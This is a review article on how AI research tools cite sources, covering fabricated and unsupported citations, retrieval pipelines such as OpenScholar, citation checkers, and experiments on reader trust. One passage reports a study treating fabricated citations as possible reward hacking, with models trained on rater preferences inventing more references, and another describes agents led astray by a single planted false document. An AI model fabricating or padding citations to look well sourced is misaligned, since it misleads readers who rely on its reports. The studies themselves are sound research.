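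A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim beside it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer 222 clinical questions from sections of medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but a model acting as judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. The quotations were mostly incomplete rather than irrelevant. When the team searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1 per cent. A claim without full support may still be true, but a reader can't verify it from the quotation alone.

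### Supported statements that are false

A statement can pass every check so far and still be wrong because its source is wrong. Liu and colleagues wrote that verifiability is not the same as factuality. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their standard, so a faithful summary of a paper with invented data counts as fully attributable.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web, and scored faithfulness to the source separately from the suitability of the source. A personal blog cited on a medical question, for example, counts as unsuitable. Of all the citations, 19.8 per cent failed only because the source was the wrong type, and would have passed if scored for support alone. The suitability score is crude, since it goes by the type of publication and a blogger can be right, but support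 scores don't measure suitability at all.

Retracted papers are a harder case, because they look like suitable sources. "According to this paper, s" remains true after a journal withdraws the paper. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted articles. Each tool's overviews included between two and eight of these articles without a warning. The three tools marketed for research included six to eight, no better than the general chatbots. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models without web access on 161 well-known retracted articles. The models failed to identify 82 to 88 per cent of the articles as retracted, often replying that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

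A tool could avoid citing retracted papers by automatically checking each source against public retraction notices before citing it, much as ResearchQA's program looks up each quotation. There is no comparable record of papers that are wrong but have not been retracted.

### True statements without a single source

The opposite problem is a true statement that no document contains. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, which run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The total of 558 minutes may not appear in any of the sources, but the reader can get it by adding the three figures, assuming that each refers to the cinema version. The attribution rule allows this, and so does Liu and colleagues' treatment of joint support. A tool that used only sentences found in a single passage would score well but produce much less useful syntheses. The reasoning steps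 in Rasheed and colleagues' graph would let the reader check the addition as well as the three figures.

Claims of absence are harder to verify. "No trial has tested this drug in children" may be true and important, but there is no paper to cite for it unless someone has already reviewed the field. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a checker for legal answers, lists such claims as a known difficulty. A tool could cite its search, including the terms, databases and date, so that a reader could repeat it, although this takes much longer than reading a passage.

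### How far automatic checkers can be trusted

Crowdworkers in the 2023 audit took about four minutes to check each answer with citations, so recent studies mostly use a language model or a smaller classifier to judge whether sources support claims. These checkers do not always agree with people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with a model 69 per cent of the time on whether a claim had full support. The model was more lenient in 85 per cent of the disagreements.

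Citation checkers also give different results from one another. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same scientific answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent. On a separate set of claims that people had labelled, the most lenient checker correctly identified 90 per cent of the supported claims but only 54 per cent of the unsupported ones. The strictest correctly identified 97 per cent of the unsupported claims but only 25 per cent of the supported ones, so much of the 18 per cent is probably false alarms. Two papers may therefore report different rates of unsupported citations simply because they used different checkers.

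A more expensive checker may not be more accurate. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight language models on 624 claims with their citations and found no statistically significant difference in how well they judged whether the source supported the claim. A person made the reference labels by correcting the verdicts of six language models, so the comparison could miss errors that all models share. Checkers also depend on the program that splits an answer into claims. *GANDR*'s checker caught 87.5 per cent of the claims that two law-trained annotators questioned, but the annotators saw only the claims on the checker's list, so neither they nor the checker examined any claim that the splitting step dropped.

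Goo and colleagues suggest fixing the catch rate in advance. An operator collects citations that people have labelled unsupported, runs the checker on them and sorts its scores from low to high. To catch at least a fraction 1 − α of bad citations, the operator flags everything at or below the score in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

where n is the number of labelled citations. With 199 of them and a target of 90 per cent, the cut-off is the 180th score. The guarantee holds only if future errors resemble the labelled ones. When the team set the cut-off using easy errors, in which the cited passage came from an unrelated part of the paper, it caught 90 per cent of similar errors but only 37 per cent of harder ones, in which the passage was on topic and did not support the claim. Errors on topic are the kind that a hurried reader would miss too.

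### Whether better models make provenance unnecessary

A reader of a synthesis of dozens of papers needs to know which paper supports which claim, even if every claim is correct. Some researchers expect larger models to remove the need for provenance, meaning a record of where each claim came from. They argue that people might trust a tool that was almost never wrong as they trust a pocket calculator, without asking to see its working. Rasheed and colleagues reply that this confuses the quality of a text with the accuracy of its attribution.

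In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' study of clinical questions, three small models failed to attach a genuine quotation to more than 40 per cent of their claims, while the others managed it for over 90 per cent. Better models therefore copy more reliably, but among those others, the share of all claims fully supported by genuine quotations ranged from 33 to 78 per cent. GPT-5 mini scored highest, ahead of the larger GPT-5.4 and far ahead of Claude Opus 5. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will show enough of its evidence.

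Rasheed and colleagues also make the stronger claim that scale cannot fix these errors. They argue that retrieval ranks papers by similarity, and that a paper refuting a treatment resembles one supporting it. This fairly describes the search step, but a model can read the papers after finding them. Goo and colleagues found that a small checker gave supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and refuting ones 0.50, even though both used almost the same vocabulary. Better reading could well reduce such errors further.

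Verifiability is useful even if a tool is almost never wrong. A correct sentence may leave out details a reader needs, such as whether a result came from mice or people, or from one trial or twenty. Someone also has to check a good sample of the tool's answers against their sources to establish that it is this accurate.

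## How citations are generated and how they fail

How hard a citation is to check depends partly on how the tool produced it. A tool can recall a reference from the model's parameters, retrieve papers and then write from them, or write the text first and look for sources afterwards. Many products mix these methods. Any of them can produce a fabricated reference, an unsupported citation, or an answer that leaves out papers that disagree with it. A reader who checks every reference will find the fabricated and unsupported ones, but can't tell from the answer which papers the tool left out.

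### Recalling a reference from the weights

When a model works from its weights alone, as Galactica did, it generates a reference token by token, like any other text. If a paper is famous, its reference appeared many times in the training text, so the most likely tokens are the right ones. If the paper is obscure, the most likely tokens come from many papers on the same topic and can combine into a title that nobody has written.

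Some parts of a reference are easier to guess than others. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1 per cent of cases, the year in 95.8 per cent and the author list in 51.7 per cent. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the coauthors. Identifiers are harder still to guess, because a digital object identifier (DOI) is close to an arbitrary string. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an evaluation across 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate field.

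Overall, 55.4 per cent of the responses were fabricated, but the rate ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for the very small Ministral 3B. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3 per cent of responses were fabricated and 31.8 per cent were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low largely because it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests. Of the references it supplied, 21.3 per cent were fabricated, compared with 13.0 per cent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. The test may be harsher than ordinary use, since 50 of the passages contained a fabricated reference when published, and there may be no suitable paper to cite for some of them.

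Results in computer science are similar. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models generate 375,440 references across 40 research areas, and between 14.23 and 94.93 per cent were fabricated, depending on the model. Because the rates vary so much, a single figure for how often AI makes up references means very little.

Gaps in a model's knowledge may not fully explain fabricated citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions given further training, such as instruction tuning and preference training. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the fabrication rate rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent after further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in most of the base models, and the change was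 47.8 percentage points greater in the further-trained models. Asking for citations also had more effect than asking for an equally long answer, though the gap was 28.4 points in one analysis and 12.6 in another.

We would expect this if raters reward answers that look well sourced without opening the sources. Naboulsi also trained a scoring program on surface features of citations alone, and it scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But he considers the explanation about raters unproven, because a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce references on request. His models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

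### Retrieving papers first: OpenScholar

With retrieval, the model receives the question and numbered passages, and cites passages by number. The software can then copy the title, authors and DOI from the database record, so the model never has to write them. A model can still write a number that matches no passage, but this is rare and easy to detect. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a supplied list, and at most 1.2 per cent of any model's citations matched no record on it.

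OpenScholar, built by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, is a well-documented example. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). OpenScholar produces an answer in five steps.

1. **Corpus.** The team split 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and put the paper's title on each block, which gave about 234 million passages.
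2. **Retriever.** A dense retriever picks the 100 passages whose lists of numbers, called embeddings, are closest to the question's. A keyword search of the Semantic Scholar database and a web search of academic sites add more candidates.
3. **Reranker.** Another model reads the question and each candidate side by side and scores how relevant the passage is. This is too slow for millions of passages but more accurate than comparing embeddings. The software also gives weight to citation counts and allows at most three passages per paper. For questions that need several papers, the best ten passages go to the writing model.
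4. **Self-feedback.** The model drafts an answer with citations, then writes up to three comments on its own draft. If a comment identifies a gap, the software searches again. The model revises the draft for each comment in turn.
5. **Citation check.** The model looks for statements that need support and adds citations from the retrieved passages where they are missing.

Asai and colleagues compared this with models that answered from their weights and listed the titles of the papers they used. According to the abstract, GPT-4o fabricated 78 to 90 per cent of its citations, but the detailed counts are 78.7 per cent in computer science and 94.8 per cent in biomedicine. A version of OpenScholar with an eight-billion-parameter model fabricated none, as its design almost guarantees. The GPT-4o they tested dates from May 2024 and is several generations old, so its figures show how a model without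 retrieval performed then and are no guide to current models.

Asai and colleagues rate OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with that of human experts, but its small model scored only between 43 and 57 out of 100 on the four sets of questions that needed several papers. The score is the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. GPT-4o without retrieval scored below 1 on all four sets. The measure is rather strict, because a sentence gets no credit for a citation attached to the sentence next to it. PaperQA2, a rival retrieval system, had similar scores but cost at least a hundred times as much.

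Retrieval improved the answers themselves much less. Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス* (2026) reports that in the published version, OpenScholar's correctness was 6.1 per cent higher than GPT-4o's and 5.5 per cent higher than PaperQA2's.

The team also removed components one at a time and measured the citation score on 100 computer science questions.

| Pipeline | Small OpenScholar model | GPT-4o as the writing model |
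|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.9 | 39.5 |
| No reranker | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| No self-feedback | 50.2 | 31.0 |
| No citation check | 44.0 | 30.6 |

Removing the reranker did the most damage, which suggests that a model cites badly mostly when it has poor passages to cite. Self-feedback helped GPT-4o but slightly hurt the small model's citations. Adding more passages doesn't make up for ranking them poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, the base for the team's own model, cited worse as the number of passages grew beyond ten, and its score fell as low as 10.

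### What the experts preferred

Sixteen experts compared OpenScholar's answers with answers that PhD students and postdoctoral researchers had written in about an hour each. The experts preferred the small model's answer to the human one 51 per cent of the time and the GPT-4o version's 70 per cent of the time, with some ties. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without retrieval 32 per cent of the time.

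These preferences are weak evidence about citation quality. In a sample of 59 explanations, only 9 per cent mentioned citations as a reason for the choice, and the most common reason was coverage. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is barely enough time to read both answers, let alone open the papers. On the same set of questions, the GPT-4o version had a worse citation score than the small model (37.5 against 42.8), yet experts in the field preferred it far more often and rated it as much better organised.

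Length could also have swayed the experts' preferences. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two versions' answers averaged 1,447 and 706 words, and the experts' answers 424. But when the team cut 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 333 words, experts still preferred them or called a tie 75 per cent of the time, almost the same as before. Some experts complained that the papers cited were outdated or not the most representative. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the developers think such systems cannot fully automate synthesizing scientific literature.

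### Finding a source after writing

OpenScholar's last step uses, on a small scale, a method that some tools use for the whole answer. The model writes a sentence from its weights, then the software searches an index for that sentence and cites the best match. The cited paper is real because it comes from the index, but the model did not use it to write the sentence. If the model writes that a drug works in children and only adult trials exist, the search will return an adult trial as the closest match.

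The method can work well when a separate check follows and the software is allowed to leave a sentence uncited. In the study of clinical guidelines by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a later search for better quotations more than doubled the share of fully supported claims. But those claims came from the same guideline sections that the software searched. A sentence written from the model's weights may have no supporting source, and a tool that must cite something will then cite a source that doesn't support the sentence.

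Topaz and colleagues suggest a related remedy for recalled references. The models in their study named a real paper in more than 40% of responses, so software could look up the title and replace the model's guesses at the authors and identifier with the correct details. This would fix the reference but wouldn't show that the paper supports the claim.

### Why search matches the topic and not the finding

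A retriever finds papers on the right topic, whichever way their results point. A common measure of how close two embeddings are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, representing zinc, colds and whether the treatment works. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.) The claim "zinc shortens colds" might be (3, 3, 1), a trial that found no benefit (3, 3, −1), and a paper on zinc mining (3, 0, 0). The claim's similarity to the trial is (9 + 9 − 1) ÷ 19, or 0.89, while its similarity to the mining paper is 0.69. The trial scores higher because it shares nearly all its vocabulary with the claim, and their one point of disagreement barely lowers the score.

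Training does little to change this. Asai and colleagues trained their retriever on papers without labels, so it never learned which passages agree with each other. They trained the reranker on relevance scores from 1 to 5 that another language model had assigned, and a trial that refutes a claim is just as relevant as one that confirms it. A search engine should return both, but this becomes a fault when a tool treats a close match as support.

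Contrary evidence can also fail to reach the model. Ten passages can't represent a field of two hundred papers. OpenScholar's corpus contains only open-access papers, and its other searches may find only the abstracts of others. Weighting by citation count may also lower the ranking of a recent refutation, which has had little time to collect citations.

Tools differ in how much of the literature they leave out. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared the reviews that Claude, NotebookLM and Codex wrote of 102 articles. Claude cited 79 of them, including all 18 that the researchers considered substantial. Codex cited 27 and missed five of the 18. One human reviewer ranked Claude's review first and the other ranked Codex's first. The researchers argue that citing every article is a failure to judge which ones matter.

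### One misleading document

A tool can also find the contrary evidence and ignore it. *DRNoise* (2026) gave research agents 100 questions whose answers they had to piece together from business records. One question asked which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a given date and had also delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records led to the right answer, but no single document stated it. The researchers then kept all the original records and added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright.

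| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record for all 100 questions, but it stopped searching sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It collected a complete chain of records for only 16 questions, down from 45. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, so that it didn't have to search, it answered 91 questions correctly. This suggests that it could usually resolve the conflict when it had enough evidence, and that its errors came mostly from not gathering enough.

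A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. Instructions that warned specifically about summaries raised it to 64 or 67, but to write them the designer must know what kind of false document to expect. Presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post made the agent less likely to adopt it, though the agent still adopted it on 54 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

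Scientific literature is easier to handle than the basic *DRNoise* test in one respect, since a paper normally states its own finding. In the closest variant of the test, a truthful report also stated the right answer directly. GPT-5.4 then got 63 right, up from 12 but still well below its score without the false document. A research tool that finds one confident review article and several trials with contrary results could plausibly make the same mistake.

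### Where research agents lose their sources

In a research agent, several models pass notes to one another before the report is written, and a citation can be lost at each handover. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three leading open-source agents. For each faulty sentence in a report, their program checked whether the model that wrote it had been faithful to its inputs. If it had, the program checked the model that had supplied those inputs, and kept working backwards until it found the error.

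A model in the chain can state something that its inputs don't support. It can also rely on a note that has no citation, or use cited notes and drop some or all of the necessary citations.

Citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, the model that assembles the report. About 31 per cent of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes by number, and readers cannot open those notes. TrajectoryKit runs on a small model throughout, and 95 per cent of its errors were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source.

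The share of errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably somewhat inflated, because the program works backwards through the chain and stops at the first error it finds. When the orchestrator and an earlier model have both made mistakes, the program attributes the error to the orchestrator. On its own inputs, AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 30.9 per cent of sentences, while the researcher model that wrote notes for it did so in 70.8 per cent. Short extracts from single documents were wrong only 3.8 per cent of the time.

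To try to fix this, Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, and citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent on a larger set of 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. The standard errors are nearly as large as these gains, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

### Links that lead nowhere

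Even a tool with web search can give a web address that doesn't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten commercial systems and found that between 5 and 18 per cent were dead. To check whether the dead pages had ever existed, they looked up each link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3 to 13 per cent of all links were invented. They call these figures lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, which pushes the figures up.

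The two deep research agents together invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for models with ordinary search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3 per cent of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 per cent, a lower rate than most of the models with ordinary search, so the agents' higher combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent rather than research agents in general. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems blend the addresses of pages they have retrieved, while others may cite only pages they have visited.

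In a second test with newer models, the share of dead links also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in medicine. All these systems date from 2024 and 2025.

Dead links are among the easiest citation errors to fix. When Rao and colleagues had three models correct their own answers with a link checker, the share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0 per cent to below 1 per cent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged. The checker also couldn't classify 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. Academic publishers often block such visitors, so a science tool will have this problem more than most.

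### What automatic checks catch

A database lookup tests whether a reference exists. Xu and colleagues' program extracts the title from a reference, searches bibliographic databases and then the web, and accepts the reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90 per cent similar, letter by letter. Only 0.4 per cent of references to real papers scored 90 per cent or lower.

They ran the program on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from machine learning and computer security conferences. It flagged 2,530, which 16 people checked by hand over about a month. They confirmed that 739, in 604 papers, were invalid. About seven in ten flags were false alarms, but the program had reduced millions of references to a number that people could check. The share of papers with an invalid reference was 1.61 per cent in 2025, up from an average of 0.89 per cent over the previous five years.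 Yin (2026) estimates in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 2025 papers in four large archives contain about 147,000 hallucinated citations.

Because the program compares only titles, it accepts a real title with invented coauthors, which was the most common error Topaz and colleagues found in otherwise sound references. It could also accept a false title that is close to a real one. For example, "Low-dose aspirin for the primary prevention of stroke in men" and the same title ending in "women" would belong to different papers, but they differ by only two letters in 62 characters. Topaz and colleagues reviewed every match by hand to guard against this.

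Passage matching, which ResearchQA uses, catches altered quotations but can't assess a paraphrase or spot a genuine quotation that is irrelevant. Both tasks require an entailment model, which judges whether a source supports a claim. An entailment model is the only one of these checks that can distinguish a trial that confirms a claim from one that refutes it, but it is also the least reliable. The model that Hirsch and colleagues used to classify errors agreed with people on 76 per cent of 50 sentences.

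An entailment model also checks only the passages it receives. In *DRNoise*, an agent that adopted the wrong answer could cite a real document that stated it word for word, and the citation would pass every check described here. To catch the error, a tool would have to search for evidence against its own answer and compare it with the supporting evidence.

### Error rates in late 2026

The latest results suggest that fabricated references are becoming rare in some settings. Губайловский's report in a Russian technology magazine, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models almost never cited works that don't exist. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, from November 2026, found no invented references in any of its scored searches or reviews.

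This is far from the 35.3 per cent that Topaz and colleagues measured for models released earlier in the year. The most likely reason is that they switched off web search and asked for one specific missing reference, while the tools in the November test could search or work from real articles. Readers therefore need to know whether a tool looked up its references, and this may matter more than the model it runs on.

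The November test still found wrong titles attached to real articles, wrong page numbers and seven quotations that NotebookLM had altered. One quotation credited to an article came from a referee's comment on it. Readers are less likely to notice errors like these than an invented paper, because the reference leads to a real article on the right subject.

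## What citations do to readers' trust and checking

A reader can catch an altered quotation or a citation that doesn't support its claim only by reading the source. Many readers never open it, so it also matters how the citation itself affects them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, describe two possible effects of citations. Citations may help people catch errors, because a reader with doubts can open the link, compare it with the answer and reject the answer if the two conflict. They may also make wrong answers as well as right ones more believable, because people notice citations as a sign of authority but seldom inspect them.

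If the checking view is right, citations should lead readers to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and readers should trust answers with good references more than answers with bad ones. They should also open a fair number of the links. If the badge view is right, citations should raise trust in every answer, whatever the quality of the references, and hardly anyone should open them. Both views could be true of different readers, or of the same reader at different times.

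### A large experiment on trust

The biggest test so far supports the badge view, though less firmly than its summary suggests. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI search had given to nine queries. They randomly assigned participants to six groups of about 800 and varied only how the answers were presented, not their wording. One group saw the plain AI answer, and another saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result. The other four each saw the AI answer with one addition: reference links, coloured highlighting, a paragraph explaining how AI search works, or "social feedback", a line stating what percentage of users had found such answers helpful.

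Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and bias. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend. Three of the designs came in two versions, and each participant in those groups saw both across the nine queries. In the table, "n.s." marks differences that chance could easily produce.

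| What readers saw | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference links | Plain AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Highlighting, both versions | Plain AI answer | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Explanation of AI search | Plain AI answer | −0.011 (n.s.) | +0.011 (n.s.) |
| Social feedback, both versions | Plain AI answer | +0.018 (n.s.) | +0.022 (n.s.) |
| Ordinary search result | Plain AI answer | +0.043 (n.s.) | +0.141 |
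| One bad reference | All references valid | −0.021 (n.s.) | −0.008 (n.s.) |
| Low-confidence highlighting only | Low and high together | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| Negative feedback (5–35% found it helpful) | Positive feedback (65–95%) | −0.213 | −0.286 |

References raised trust slightly, by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as separate evidence, which makes the effect look more certain than it is. Li and Aral also randomly reshuffled people among the groups to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. This gave a p-value of 0.03, so the effect is probably real.

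To test the effect of bad references, the researchers replaced one link in the answer with a broken link for five queries, and with a working link to an irrelevant page for two. They left out the other two queries because Google's original answers already contained errors. One of these answers, on how governments fight inflation, listed policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about deflation. Participants hardly reacted to the bad links. The margin of error rules out a fall in trust of much more than 0.05 points.

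The badge view predicts this, but the other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when all of an answer's references are invented. Participants with references spent about six seconds longer on each page than those without, and made one extra click for every three pages. Six seconds is hardly enough to read a source, and most people who never opened the bad link couldn't have known it was bad.

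In Li and Aral's study, green highlighting marked statements for which a search had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence, but people saw either orange alone or both colours together, never green alone. If the two versions appeared about equally often, the figures in the table imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while the mixture left it almost unchanged. People seem to have reacted to the warnings rather than to highlighting itself, which is roughly what a designer would want.

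The experiment also provides little evidence about scientific questions. Five of the queries were policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and two more concerned inflation policy and jobs lost to AI. Only the queries on adult vaccines and climate change come close to what a scientific reference tool would answer. References had no significant effect on trust for either, although a test on a single query could easily miss an effect this small. Trust was self-reported, and Li and Aral did not vary whether the answers were right, so they can't say whether references made anyone accept a false one.

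### Sources, explanations and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with three source links, with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), or with both.

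| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The right-hand column measures overreliance, which starts high because the team deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six, as the checking view predicts. Explanations raised agreement with both. This is a problem for fluent answers, which consist mostly of supporting detail.

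Three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers contained contradictions. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. Preference training can remove such contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that their tuned model learned to defend wrong answers consistently.

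Kim's study and Li and Aral's measured different things, so Kim's result doesn't necessarily contradict theirs. Kim and colleagues also asked participants how well Theta had justified each answer. When a wrong answer had no explanation, sources raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7, even though they made people less likely to accept the answer. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that sources make wrong answers more persuasive. In a review of such experiments, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) recommend measuring scepticism, verification and reliance separately, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. They found that nearly every study measures reliance and few measure the other two.

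Kim's experiment also tested sources under favourable conditions. All the links were real and relevant, and most led to accurate pages, so a reader who opened one after a wrong answer would usually find that it disagreed. But when a tool has taken its answer from a misleading document, as in *DRNoise*, a reader who opens that document will find that it supports the answer. Kim and colleagues suspect that poor sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

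Their figures also show that sources without an explanation gave the best protection against wrong answers, but people given both sources and an explanation were more likely to accept right ones. If the rates in the table held for any tool, people using one that is right 90 per cent of the time would answer correctly 69 per cent of the time with sources only and 74 per cent with both. The two designs would give equal accuracy if the tool were right about 57 per cent of the time. The rates would probably shift as people learned how good the tool was, but removing explanations from a fairly accurate tool would need to have large benefits to justify the loss in correct answers.

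### Citations that win votes

People choosing between two answers seem to favour the one with more citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and voted for the better answer. The team analysed about 12,000 votes by fitting the same kind of formula that reward models use, with added terms for features of the answers. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win, with coefficients of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations.

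For about 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also be more thorough in ways the formula doesn't capture. Even so, developers who train models on such votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. This lends some support to Naboulsi's unproven explanation that models fabricate references because raters reward answers that look well sourced.

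In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because checking exposed the bad ones, or because people who already distrusted an answer were more likely to check its citations.

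### How often readers open the links

In everyday searching, people "very rarely clicked on the sources cited" in Google's AI summaries, according to a Pew Research Center study. The Decoder reports that the study tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. When a search produced an AI summary, people clicked a source link inside it 1 per cent of the time and an ordinary search result 8 per cent of the time. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result 15 per cent of the time.

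The rate was much higher in Kim's experiment, where participants opened at least one link in about 26 per cent of the tasks that offered them. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one in all four of their tasks with links. In a preliminary study, the team watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. These participants checked the sources in 64 per cent of the tasks where ChatGPT gave any, though being watched probably made them more careful.

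Of the three figures, only the 1 per cent comes from ordinary use, but many of those searches must have been for things nobody needs to verify. A doctor looking up a dose has more reason to click on a source. The experimental figures suggest that people can check much more than they usually do, and the question is what would make checking worth the effort.

Checking the links helped to some extent. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from who clicked. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a link after a wrong answer from Theta still answered incorrectly, although the sources were mostly accurate.

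### Lower trust without more editing

We might expect researchers reading papers in a technical field to check more than the public does. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Their interface, also called PaperTrail, splits the model's answer and the source papers into separate claims and matches them. It shows which claims in the answer have evidence, which have none, and which claims in the papers the answer left out. In the comparison interface, which worked more like a commercial chatbot with citations, clicking a highlighted part of the answer brought up the source text.

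Each participant edited two model-written drafts of about 300 words about four papers on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with the ordinary interface. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary interface (4.22). But they kept about as much of the model's text with either. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the participant changed nothing, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

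Lack of time seems to explain much of this. The team suggested about twenty minutes per draft, the software was slow, and more than half the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote that the pressure made them depend on the AI more and spend less time checking. Another made no edits and used the session to question the model about its answers.

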